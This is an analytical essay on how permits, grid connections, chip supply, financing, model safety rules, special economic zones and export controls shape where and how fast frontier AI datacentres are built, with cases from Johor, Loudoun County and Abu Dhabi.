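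The law partly determines the order in which datacentres are approved and built. Anthropic expects a frontier datacentre to take 18 to 24 months to build. Nearly all approvals except the grid connection come before construction, so Anthropic calculated in 2025 that a gigawatt site would need them by 2026 to be running by 2028. EPA's proposal on early construction would change this order, which could save months.

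### Turbines, transformers and the grid

The Dutch bank Rabobank estimates that getting a grid connection in America takes 36 to 84 months, while building a datacentre takes 12 to 24 months. Even with a 36-month wait, a developer could spend a year on permits and two years on construction and have the datacentre finished by the time the grid connection was ready.

Some of the wait for a grid connection comes from regulation, since the companies that study each request follow rules set by FERC and the states. Most of it seems to come from the number of requests. Jeremie Eliahou of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and datacentres, says AI laboratories have asked to connect about one terawatt (1,000 gigawatts), according to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026). That is about fifty times the total capacity of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, which is 20.4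 gigawatts including cooling.

Developers will never build most of the datacentre capacity for which they have requested grid connections. SynMax, a construction data company, counted nearly 600 datacentre projects scheduled to open in 2026, totalling more than 30 gigawatts. It now expects about 200 projects, totalling about 10 gigawatts, to open that year. Abolishing grid connection studies wouldn't add power lines, but better rules could clear out speculative requests or sooner connect customers that can cut their power use when the grid is strained.

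Generators are scarce too. SemiAnalysis expects the grid to gain little new capacity that can run on demand before 2028, and Rabobank puts the wait for the heaviest gas turbines at three to seven years. Developers are therefore buying smaller equipment and putting it next to the datacentre. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, can arrive in 90 days. Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 gigawatts of on-site power in 2026, SemiAnalysis reports, and Google is installing 930 megawatts of off-grid turbines at a campus in Armstrong County.

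Permits are more likely to delay a project when its equipment arrives quickly. The air agency has plenty of time to process a permit while a developer waits five years for a turbine, but a generator delivered in three months may sit idle until the permit is issued. Developers who have avoided the equipment shortage therefore have the most to gain from a waiver.

According to Anthropic, transformers and circuit breakers from American factories take about three years to arrive. A determined buyer can sometimes move much faster. xAI built the substation for its first Memphis site in 97 days, according to the newsletter article *The Factory That Changed Everything*. The substation was ready in August 2024, but the Tennessee Valley Authority's board didn't approve the 150 megawatts it was meant to carry until November. xAI had asked for another 150 megawatts by May 2025, according to Cleanview,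 which tracks energy projects, and the board approved them in February 2026. Both approvals seem slow for a customer with its own substation, though the Authority also had to consider whether it had enough electricity to sell. xAI ran gas turbines while it waited.

### Chips, workers and money

Permits affect where companies put their chips but not how many chips factories can make. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of servers costs about $44 billion, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, reports that he expects a severe shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. He thinks electricity is the easier problem and that the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year.

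That would easily cover the 10 gigawatts SynMax expects for 2026, but not the almost 30 gigawatts a year that new American datacentres would need at the construction rate in McKinsey's *Powering AI*. If Patel is right about memory, a waiver that speeds up one site will mostly take chips from another. The country's total computing power would stay about the same, but a company that wanted enough chips in one place for a huge training run might still gain.

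There is also a shortage of workers, especially electricians, which regulatory waivers can't fix. But companies can build faster by changing what they build. TBPN Digest reports that Meta is putting some of its chips in tents, with a target of six months from start to finish. If that becomes common, slow permits and grid connections will delay projects that would once have been waiting on construction anyway.

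Whether money is a constraint is disputed. Anthropic announced $50 billion of American datacentres in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for buildings at five sites. The chip supplier Broadcom agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on the largest part of the Broadcom-backed debt and 8.5% on the chip debt without that backing. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term.

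The Information, a technology news site, calls capital the main bottleneck because meeting a McKinsey forecast for 2030 could take nearly $7 trillion. The two claims concern different years, so both could be right. But Anthropic's loans depended on suppliers being willing to take some of the risk, and the largest technology companies can't pay for much more growth out of their own earnings. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending by five of them was on course to exceed the cash generated by their operations within months.

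### How long the largest sites took

The dates in the table come from Epoch AI's pages *Colossus 2*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. The power figures cover only computing hardware, and the months are counted from the first land clearing.

| Site | Land clearing | First computing power | Near full gigawatt scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | 239 MW, October 2025 (8 months) | 946 MW, June 2026 (16 months) |
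| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | 103 MW, September 2025 (16 months) | 824 MW, November 2026, estimated (29 months) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | 398 MW, June 2025 (16 months) | 910 MW, March 2026 (25 months) |

Colossus 2 has kept growing. Epoch AI's latest list puts it at 1,246 megawatts, making it the largest site in the world, ahead of New Carlisle.

These dates show that companies can build at this scale in about two years, and sometimes much less. That period includes little of the time spent getting permits, because Epoch AI counts from the first visible work on the land, when a developer already has most of its approvals. The dates are also approximate. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished.

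At Abilene, a 200-megawatt substation from 2022 could supply the first two buildings while workers finished a much larger substation. At New Carlisle, Amazon had begun preparing the land for the next fourteen buildings before the application for their air permit was filed in May 2026. Epoch AI expects those buildings to open in March 2028. If Amazon can keep working while the agency reviews the application, the review could take well over a year without delaying the opening.

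SemiAnalysis says that xAI built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI fifteen. But xAI started with existing facilities. It already had a large building in Memphis, and it bought a former power station in Southaven, where it ran the disputed turbines. If it had waited until Mississippi approved the permanent turbines in March 2026, and had found no other power, the first part of Colossus 2 would have opened about five months later than it did. That estimate is rough, but this is one of the few cases where we can estimate how much time a company saved by ignoring a permit rule.

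### American and Chinese power stations

China added about ten times as much generating capacity as the United States did in 2024, and Anthropic cites quick permits as a reason. Chinese construction permits typically take three to six months, and the national government limits how many days a city may spend on one. Local governments also depend on income from leasing land, so officials have a financial reason to approve projects.

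Demand also explains a lot of the gap. American electricity use grew by less than 1% a year for two decades, so utilities had little reason to build. Power line construction is a rough test of how much regulation matters. American companies built an average of 1,700 miles of high-voltage line a year from 2010 to 2014, but 55 miles in 2023. NEPA, the Clean Air Act and state approval of power lines applied throughout, so those rules can't by themselves explain the 97% drop. They can still slow a recovery, because new lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005.

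Faster permits would also add less to the yearly total than the comparison with China suggests. A country where every power station waits three years for approval can finish as many each year as one where the wait is six months, as long as developers keep applying. Cutting the wait brings forward the projects already in the queue, which is a large but one-time gain. A lasting increase has to come from projects that would otherwise have failed or never started. There would certainly be some, but I wouldn't attribute most of a tenfold gap to them. China also built a record amount of solar and wind capacity in 2024, and solar and wind farms on average produce much less than their rated capacity.

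China's extra power hasn't given it the largest datacentres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of hardware and as much computing capacity as about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Colossus 2 got about two and a half times as much computing per megawatt in June 2026. A Chinese developer using Huawei's chips therefore needs far more electricity for the same training run, which offsets some of China's advantage in power.

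### The price of model rules

Rules on AI models could also slow training, though few can stop it. In December 2025, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He began with the cost of testing models for catastrophic abilities.

Alexander estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, have annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a company to do the same work at higher salaries. OpenAI's next large model might cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most about 0.1% to the cost. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1% in total. Alexander adds perhaps another 1% for rules that campaigners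 may seek next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

He estimates that the United States has 10 times as much computing power as China. If regulation makes training 2% more expensive, the largest American training run would be about 9.8 times the size of the largest Chinese run, instead of 10 times.

Rohit Krishnan argues in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, on his blog Strange Loop Canon, that this leaves out the main burden, because a company can't keep compliance separate from the rest of its work. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees (2.5%) work in its legal department, but he says the department strains the business far more than that share suggests. Rules also tend to accumulate, as they did for banks after 2008, and the young researchers that labs want to hire may dislike compliance work.

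Alexander replied in the comments on Strange Loop Canon that he had already multiplied the direct cost by ten to cover this friction, and that Krishnan was therefore counting it twice. Krishnan accepted 1% to 2% as an insider's estimate of the extra cost, but objected that a percentage of the budget doesn't capture how friction limits the speed at which a company can work.

Alexander treats a tenfold lead in computing power as worth one to two years. If computing power grows at a steady rate, a 2% increase in training costs would set a developer back by log₁₀(1.02), or 0.0086, of that time, which is three to six days. A rule that delayed all training by a month would have the same effect as raising costs by 10% to 21%.

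How much regulation slows AI training depends on whether training has to wait for compliance work. A team that tests one version of a model while others train the next adds salaries but hardly any delay. A law that made everyone stop until an official had read the results could delay training far more than Alexander estimates. The American laws he discusses don't require such a stop, and a commenter on Krishnan's post pointed out that the leading laboratories already do most of what those laws require. Alexander's estimate therefore seems closer for the present rules, although Krishnan's evidence from Facebook is too imprecise to show how much slower a heavily regulated laboratory would become.

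They also disagree about how much a small delay matters. Krishnan lists five uncertainties, including how fast AI improves and how soon China catches up, and divides each into four levels, which gives 1,024 possible futures. He had Anthropic's model Claude simulate them, and the result was slightly unfavourable to regulation, though he doesn't claim the simulation is accurate. Alexander objected that it might treat a 1% slowdown as being as bad as human extinction. He thinks regulation prevents a disaster in a small but important share of futures. Krishnan doubts that the specific rules now being proposed would do that.

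Alexander's argument also assumes that China's leaders don't expect superintelligence and are content to follow a year or two behind while they put AI into factories and drones. Krishnan calls that belief unstable, both because the head of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek says he expects superintelligence and because Beijing can redirect money quickly. If the race became very close, even a delay of a few days might matter.

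### Which rules bind, and where

In the United States, air permits for on-site gas generators are the regulation most likely to slow AI training now. They matter most for developers who can get generators within months and can't wait for a grid connection. State approval of long power lines delays developers who need electricity from far away, though many avoid this by generating their own. Federal environmental review under NEPA rarely delays projects on private land.

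Zoning can decide whether a particular site gets built without mattering much nationally. Epoch AI counts a ban on future datacentres in Lordstown, Ohio, and opposition in Michigan among the risks to OpenAI's Stargate programme, which has seven American sites. Developers already favour places with gas and fewer rules. Texas has 15 of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list, more than any other state.

Some smaller countries would run short of electricity whatever their rules. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts of AI demand would take about half of France's generating capacity and 90% of Britain's.

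American export controls on chips are the clearest case of a rule holding back frontier training, which they do in China. According to Epoch AI, Chinese developers prefer Western chips for training, partly because the software for Chinese ones is unreliable. Huawei can't fill the gap because it doesn't have enough high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

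Using estimates from the Institute for Progress, Alexander says that large chip sales to China could cut the American advantage in new computing power from 10–30x to about 2x. That effect is far larger than the 2% he attributes to safety rules. The United States adopted export controls on chips because of its rivalry with China, so in this case competition produced the binding constraint.

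## The record of permissive zones

China opened its first four special economic zones in 1980. Shenzhen, the best known, was then a small town surrounded by farms and fishing villages on the Hong Kong border. It now has more than 17 million people. By 2019 governments in 145 countries had set up more than 7,000 zones, according to a United Nations count cited in VoxDev's *How Special Economic Zones promote household wealth in Africa* (2025).

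Shenzhen's growth doesn't show how much a zone can achieve, because the city might have boomed anyway. China was opening to trade, and manufacturers in Hong Kong wanted cheap land and workers nearby. To isolate a zone's effect, economists need to compare it with similar places that didn't become zones.

### What the Chinese zones achieved

Studies usually estimate a zone's effect with a method called difference-in-differences. If jobs grow by 30% in towns with a zone and by 10% in similar towns without one, the estimated effect is 20 percentage points. This works only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the zones, but governments tend to put zones in promising places.

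*The economic impact of Special Economic Zones* (Wang, 2013) reduced this problem by comparing Chinese municipalities that got zones early with others that got them later. The zones offered lower corporate taxes, cheap land and better protection of property. *Do Place-Based Policies Work?* (Wang, 2019) reports that a municipality's own zone raised its foreign investment per person by 112% on average, while zones in adjacent municipalities drew 33% away. If the two effects multiply, a municipality with its own zone and zones next door still had about 1.4 times the foreign investment per person it would have had without any zones.

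Lu, Wang and Zhu (2019), in *Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies*, used company records and maps of zone boundaries to study the village-level effects of zones created between 2005 and 2008, which were 42% of all those in China. After two years, the zones had 58% more capital, 35% more jobs and 49% more output than comparable areas. Most of the gain came from new firms. They estimated the net benefit at $15.62 billion over three years, though Wang warns that some of those firms might otherwise have opened elsewhere.

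The gains also seem to level off. *Economic Reforms and Industrial Policy in a Panel of Chinese Cities* (Alder, Shao and Zilibotti, 2013) followed 276 cities and prefectures from 1988 to 2010. A zone approved by the national government was associated with about 20% higher GDP, but the study found no permanent increase in the growth rate. The result held in inland provinces, where administrative criteria decided which cities got zones, so it probably isn't only due to officials choosing cities that were already likely to do well.

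Wang doubts that rich countries could repeat this. Chinese zones offered investors better institutions than the rest of the country did, and workers and capital couldn't easily move. In the United States and Europe, she expects zones mostly to relocate activity. Even in China, later zones did less good than early ones because they competed with existing zones. An American compute zone could offer quicker permits, but it would have the same courts and banks as neighboring counties.

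### Growth and displacement

Economists call it displacement when activity moves into a zone without growing overall. Displacement can badly distort the results of a difference-in-differences study. Suppose a new zone in one town attracts 15 jobs from a neighbouring town. The method subtracts the neighbour's loss of 15 from the zone town's gain of 15, which gives an estimate of 30 new jobs when the true number is zero.

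Adding a third town, too far away to lose jobs to the zone, solves the problem. If it still has 100 jobs, the comparison shows a gain of 15 in one neighbour and an equal loss in the other. Einiö and Overman (2020), in *The effects of supporting local business*, used a similar method to study an English programme that helped businesses in deprived areas. The government had chosen areas by their rank on a deprivation index, so places just above and just below the cut-off were much alike. Einiö and Overman divided the land on both sides of each boundary into one-kilometre bands and used the more distant bands as the comparison. The programme created no jobs overall, but it moved jobs equal to about 10% of local employment across the boundary.

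The programme mainly helped businesses with local customers. VoxEU gives the example of hairdressers, who can expand only by taking customers from others nearby, since few people travel far for a haircut. Datacentres, like other businesses that sell nationally or abroad, take business from competitors who may be hundreds of miles away. A one-kilometre band around a compute zone in Texas would therefore show no displacement, even if every chip in the zone would otherwise have gone to Ohio.

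Displacement matters if a zone is meant to create jobs, because a government that gives up tax revenue for jobs that already existed has wasted the money. But the haven argument is only that at least one permissive place can attract AI training from stricter ones, so relocation would be enough to prove it right.

Rules can push investment away. In 1998 China imposed tougher environmental controls on cities with serious air pollution. *Is There a Pollution Haven Effect?* (Lu, Wu and Yu, 2012) found that the controls cut foreign investment in those cities by 25.6%. That is a large effect, but about three-quarters of the investment remained despite the stricter rules.

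### Zones outside China

Most research before 2017 looked at famous successes. The World Bank's *Special Economic Zones* (2017) studied a broader sample of 346 zones in 22 countries. Reliable figures for individual zones were scarce, so the report used satellite data to compare the change in each zone's night-time brightness between 2007 and 2012 with the change across the whole country.

Most zones grew at about the same rate as the country around them. The successful ones grew fastest in their early years and then slowed. Corporate tax breaks, single offices for permits and independent zone regulators made very little difference. Size, low costs, an industrial past and access to large markets helped. Nearby areas also benefited, but the effect fell sharply beyond 20 kilometres. The United Nations' *World Investment Report 2019* similarly found that most zones slow to the national growth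 rate once they are built.

The World Bank's sample excludes zones that never began operating, which inflates the average. It also excludes zones larger than 1,000 hectares. Shenzhen's original zone was more than 30 times that size, so the study can't show whether another Shenzhen is possible. Night lights are also a poor measure of datacentre activity, since a windowless building can use hundreds of megawatts and look no brighter than a warehouse.

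More recent work is more favourable to zones. VoxDev describes gains in wealth, education and access to utilities among African households that live near one. Those benefits came largely through jobs and local services, but a datacentre offers few permanent jobs. The finding that tax breaks mattered little is probably the most relevant to AI. An AI company choosing a site wants a gigawatt of electricity soon, and a zone without power is unlikely to attract it at any tax rate.

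### Singapore's pause and Johor's boom

Singapore paused approvals of new large datacentres from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much land and energy. Its reasons had nothing to do with the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait, so the pause resembles an experiment in what happens when one place restricts datacentres and its neighbour doesn't.

Johor had almost no datacentre capacity in 2020. By 2024 it had 12 datacentres with a combined 397 megawatts, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, an economic research body for East and South-East Asian governments. By mid-2026 it had 1,110 megawatts in operation, 602 under construction and 2,486 in planning (Business Today's *Singapore's Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026)). In six years, Johor has built up roughly four-fifths of the capacity Singapore had in 2024, which Singapore's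 government put at about 1,400 megawatts.

Fortune (2025) reported over 1,500 megawatts for Johor for 2024, nearly four times AMRO's total. The difference is mostly one of definition. Fortune's figure comes from the consultancy DC Byte, whose *Johor* includes projects that are under construction, committed or at an early stage.

The pause clearly helped Johor. Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) credits it with sending $35 billion there, but AMRO lists several other attractions. Malaysia has plenty of water, few earthquakes and the cheapest electricity of the five large South-East Asian economies AMRO compares. Johor can use Singapore's undersea cables and engineers. Companies from the United States and China are comfortable there, and the federal government offers generous tax allowances on capital spending.

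Comparing Johor with the Klang Valley, the area around Kuala Lumpur, helps to weigh these explanations. The Klang Valley has the same national tax allowances and reputation for neutrality, and its datacentre industry is decades older. In 2024 it had 37 datacentres, three times as many as Johor, but they were small and totalled only 107 megawatts. Something specific to Johor attracted the big sites, and the obvious candidate is its location next to Singapore. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pause, because Johor would have been next to Singapore without it.

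Most of Johor's growth came after Singapore began approving datacentres again in 2022, which also makes it harder to attribute that growth to the pause. The pause could still have contributed, because construction takes a couple of years and AMRO notes that Singapore's new conditions are hard for the largest cloud companies to meet, so the restriction has partly continued for them. But the AI boom also began in late 2022 and increased demand almost everywhere. I think the pause determined where in the region the first large sites were built, while the number that followed depended on the AI boom.

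Johor's formal special economic zone, shared with Singapore, can't explain the boom, because Malaysia and Singapore signed the agreement in January 2025, when the state already had hundreds of megawatts of data centre capacity. The zone's master plan was due in March 2026. In late November, Johor's chief minister was still asking the federal government to launch it, according to The Straits Times' *Johor won't sacrifice people's well-being for data centre investments* (2026).

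Johor may already have enough computing power for frontier training. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that one campus there had 473 megawatts of hardware on 2 October 2026, equivalent to 584,000 H100 chips, or about seven times the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. Nobody has said publicly who owns the chips, so outsiders cannot tell whether they train models or run finished ones.

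### Johor's own limits

According to Carl Shulman, a haven's success should push its stricter neighbours to relax their rules. Singapore relaxed its rules in 2022, but Johor had barely started by then. Since then, the pressure has mostly run in the opposite direction, and Johor, the permissive neighbour, has become stricter.

In April 2024 Johor set up a committee of 20 state and federal agencies to check each data centre project's water, power and cooling before it could apply for planning permission. The state rejected about 30% of the applications it received between June and October that year, mainly because operators hadn't shown that they would use resources sustainably. The Business Times' *Johor data centres hit 'time to power' bottleneck* reports that up to 30% failed in 2025 as well. By then the problem was delivering electricity, because Malaysia could generate enough but the substations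 and connections weren't ready when developers needed them.

Water use led Johor to set stricter limits on datacentres. In November 2025 the state stopped approving "Tier 1" and "Tier 2" datacentres, which have simpler infrastructure and often use more water for cooling, according to The Business Times' *South-east Asia seeks data centre investments*. An official said that one of them might use 50 million litres a day. That must be an extreme case. By AMRO's rule of thumb of 4.2 million litres a day for every 100 megawatts, a site would need about 1,200 megawatts to use that much, more than the whole state had in operation. Operators of the state's 19 working datacentres requested a total of 73 million litres a day and received 21 million, about 1% of Johor's treated water (The Straits Times' *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor's treated water output*).

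In February 2026 residents of Iskandar Puteri held what was reportedly Malaysia's first protest against a datacentre, a 300-megawatt complex by the Chinese company ZDATA. They complained about dust, water pressure and the loss of the green hills behind their homes. CNA's *Malaysia's curb on non-AI data centres seen as 'strategic throttle'* describes a retiree, Ramli Paiman, who lives 150 metres from the site and says the dust makes it hard for his daughter to breathe. He leads the residents' committee but also supports the datacentre boom because his children might get jobs from it. In Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur, another project went on hold after neighbours objected to its noise, heat and traffic, according to *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026).

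None of this has stopped the industry, and some of the new limits favour AI. Malaysia's prime minister said in February that the federal government had been turning away datacentres unrelated to AI for about two years. It is rationing scarce power and water and giving AI high priority. But approved projects now need 30% local content, and ministers are considering higher electricity prices for the largest users. A property analyst quoted by Khaleej Times already sees more interest in Thailand, which may be the next permissive neighbour.

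### Loudoun County

Loudoun County in Virginia went through the same change more slowly. Early internet companies clustered there in the 1990s, and datacentres followed to be near their cables. For years the county treated datacentres in many of its business districts as a "by-right" use, so a developer who met the written standards for height, setbacks and so on could build without a hearing or a vote by the county board. Advocates of compute zones most want to avoid this kind of hearing and vote.

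The county became the largest cluster of datacentres in the world, with about 200 of them. They provide roughly a third of its revenue, which has helped it lower the tax rate on homes. The board still ended by-right approval in March 2025. New datacentres now need a special exception, which requires public hearings and a vote, though the board exempted some projects already under way.

Loudoun County is evidence against the idea that local resistance fades once people see the revenue from datacentres. Residents had seen it for years, along with the power lines and the large grey buildings next to their houses. The money may even have made refusal easier, because a county with so much datacentre revenue can afford to turn down the next building.

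By-right zoning also left other obstacles in place. In 2022 the local utility, Dominion, warned that it couldn't fully supply new datacentres in the east of the county until it had built more transmission lines, so developers who had the right to build had to wait. The county could still refuse a substation, as it did to one of the developers now suing it. Most of Loudoun's datacentres store data and run online services, while the largest training sites have gone to places like Memphis, Abilene and New Carlisle, where a company could get a huge amount of power at a single site.

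### Zones made for AI

Several governments have designed new zones or laws specifically for AI datacentres. They relax quite different things.

Britain calls its version AI Growth Zones. The first, announced in January 2025, was at Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the country's fusion energy programme. A year later there were five. The zones offer help with planning and priority for grid connections, and the government has promised cheaper electricity for those in places where the grid has power to spare, such as Scotland. They don't change any rules on AI models. Each zone was meant to be able to reach 500 megawatts by 2030, which is less than half of what Colossus 2 already has. Culham was to start with 100.

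India has relied on tax breaks. Its February 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell to the rest of the world from Indian datacentres. They have to serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, so the government still collects tax on the domestic business. A 2020 draft policy proposed special economic zones for datacentres, but the tax holiday covers services from any approved datacentre, not just those in one district. The best-known project, Google's $15 billion campus at Visakhapatnam, is due to be built in stages up to 2030. If the World Bank's finding about tax breaks applies here, Google's choice had more to do with land, cables and power than with tax.

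Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, would let a foreign government keep data in a Saudi datacentre under its own country's law, much like an embassy. Private companies could get a similar arrangement for their customers' data. This would remove one reason for foreigners to avoid Saudi datacentres, but a developer training a model on text from the internet has little need for it. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, reports that the state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity in the kingdom and that such projects depend on foreign partners.

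South Korea has considered loosening permit and grid rules for AI datacentres while adding rules on models. Under an energy law that took effect in 2024, anyone who wants 10 megawatts or more of power must pass a grid impact assessment, which is especially hard to pass around crowded Seoul. Bills put before the National Assembly in 2025 would relax this requirement for AI datacentres and combine their other permits in one procedure. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

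### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) comes closest to Shulman's picture of a haven because it is rich, it builds quickly and few local bodies can block projects. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi under a new agreement between their governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is a project of the Emirati company G42 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

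The UAE's main advantage is that state-backed companies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together (The National, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026). One new project combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with enough batteries to supply 1 gigawatt day and night from 2027. A gas plant for datacentres will add another gigawatt. The country will need both, because the full campus would use about a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE does now.

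So far this hasn't made the UAE faster than the United States. In October an executive told reporters that the first 200 megawatts were nearly finished (El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the site as under construction on 23 November, 18 months after the unveiling. The American sites Abilene, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 each had some computing power running less than 18 months after work began.

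In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon datacentres in the UAE, and in April the Iranian military named Stargate as a target in a video. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that by September the Emirati government was planning to replace the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. Some would be underground and have air defences. Every extra site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, and splitting the chips between sites can slow training. The danger of attack that Hendrycks and colleagues imagined for an American desert compound has therefore already changed the design of a real one, although the attacker was a regional enemy and wasn't competing to build superintelligence.

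| Place | What is relaxed | Power by late 2026 | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Growth Zones | Planning, grid queues, some electricity costs | Well short of the 500 MW targets | None announced |
| India | Tax on foreign cloud companies | Largest campuses still being built | None announced |
| Saudi Arabia | Data law, under a draft | None under the draft law | None announced |
| UAE campus | Little by statute; the state plans land and power together | First 200 MW nearly finished in October | None announced; OpenAI is the intended user |
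| South Korea | Permits and grid assessment | A 100 MW site at Ulsan is due in stages from 2027 | None announced |

None of the five offers looser rules on AI models as its main attraction. Companies may train models without announcing where, but a frontier training run would be difficult to hide at sites this small or unfinished.

### What an American chip licence controls

A foreign government can waive its own zoning, tax and data laws, but not American export law. That law covers Nvidia's best chips even though a Taiwanese company makes them, because their design and manufacture depend on American technology. Washington can decide how many of these chips go to the Gulf, who may own them and how the buyer must protect them.

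In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, a small fraction of what a gigawatt site would hold. Epoch AI says later reported agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 a year for the UAE. It projects that Stargate UAE will need the equivalent of about 2 million H100s when the first gigawatt is complete in early 2028. At 100,000 chips a year, two years of deliveries would be enough only if each chip matched the computing power of about ten H100s. US export limits could therefore delay the project even if the power is ready.

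Permission can also expire. According to The National, the UAE's access to advanced American chips without individual licences lasts until about April 2027, at least nine months before Epoch AI expects the campus's first gigawatt to be finished. The American government will have a chance to change the terms of access while the campus is still being built. Chips already installed would keep working, but the largest American sites are growing so quickly that a site unable to buy the next generation would soon fall behind.

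Johor is exposed in a different way, because much of its appeal is that it serves both American and Chinese companies. Tencent and Alibaba have invested there. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for re-exporting American AI chips, after the United States pressed it about smuggling to China. The American controls of November 2026 go further by restricting Chinese companies' use of datacentres abroad. Some of Johor's customers may therefore no longer be able to use the chips they came for, even though its land, water and power are unchanged.

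The United States could impose rules on AI models in a country that has none by making safety tests or incident reports a condition of its chip licences. So far, the conditions have mainly concerned security and keeping chips away from China. A country that wanted to avoid them would need another supplier, and Huawei already has too few chips to meet demand in China.
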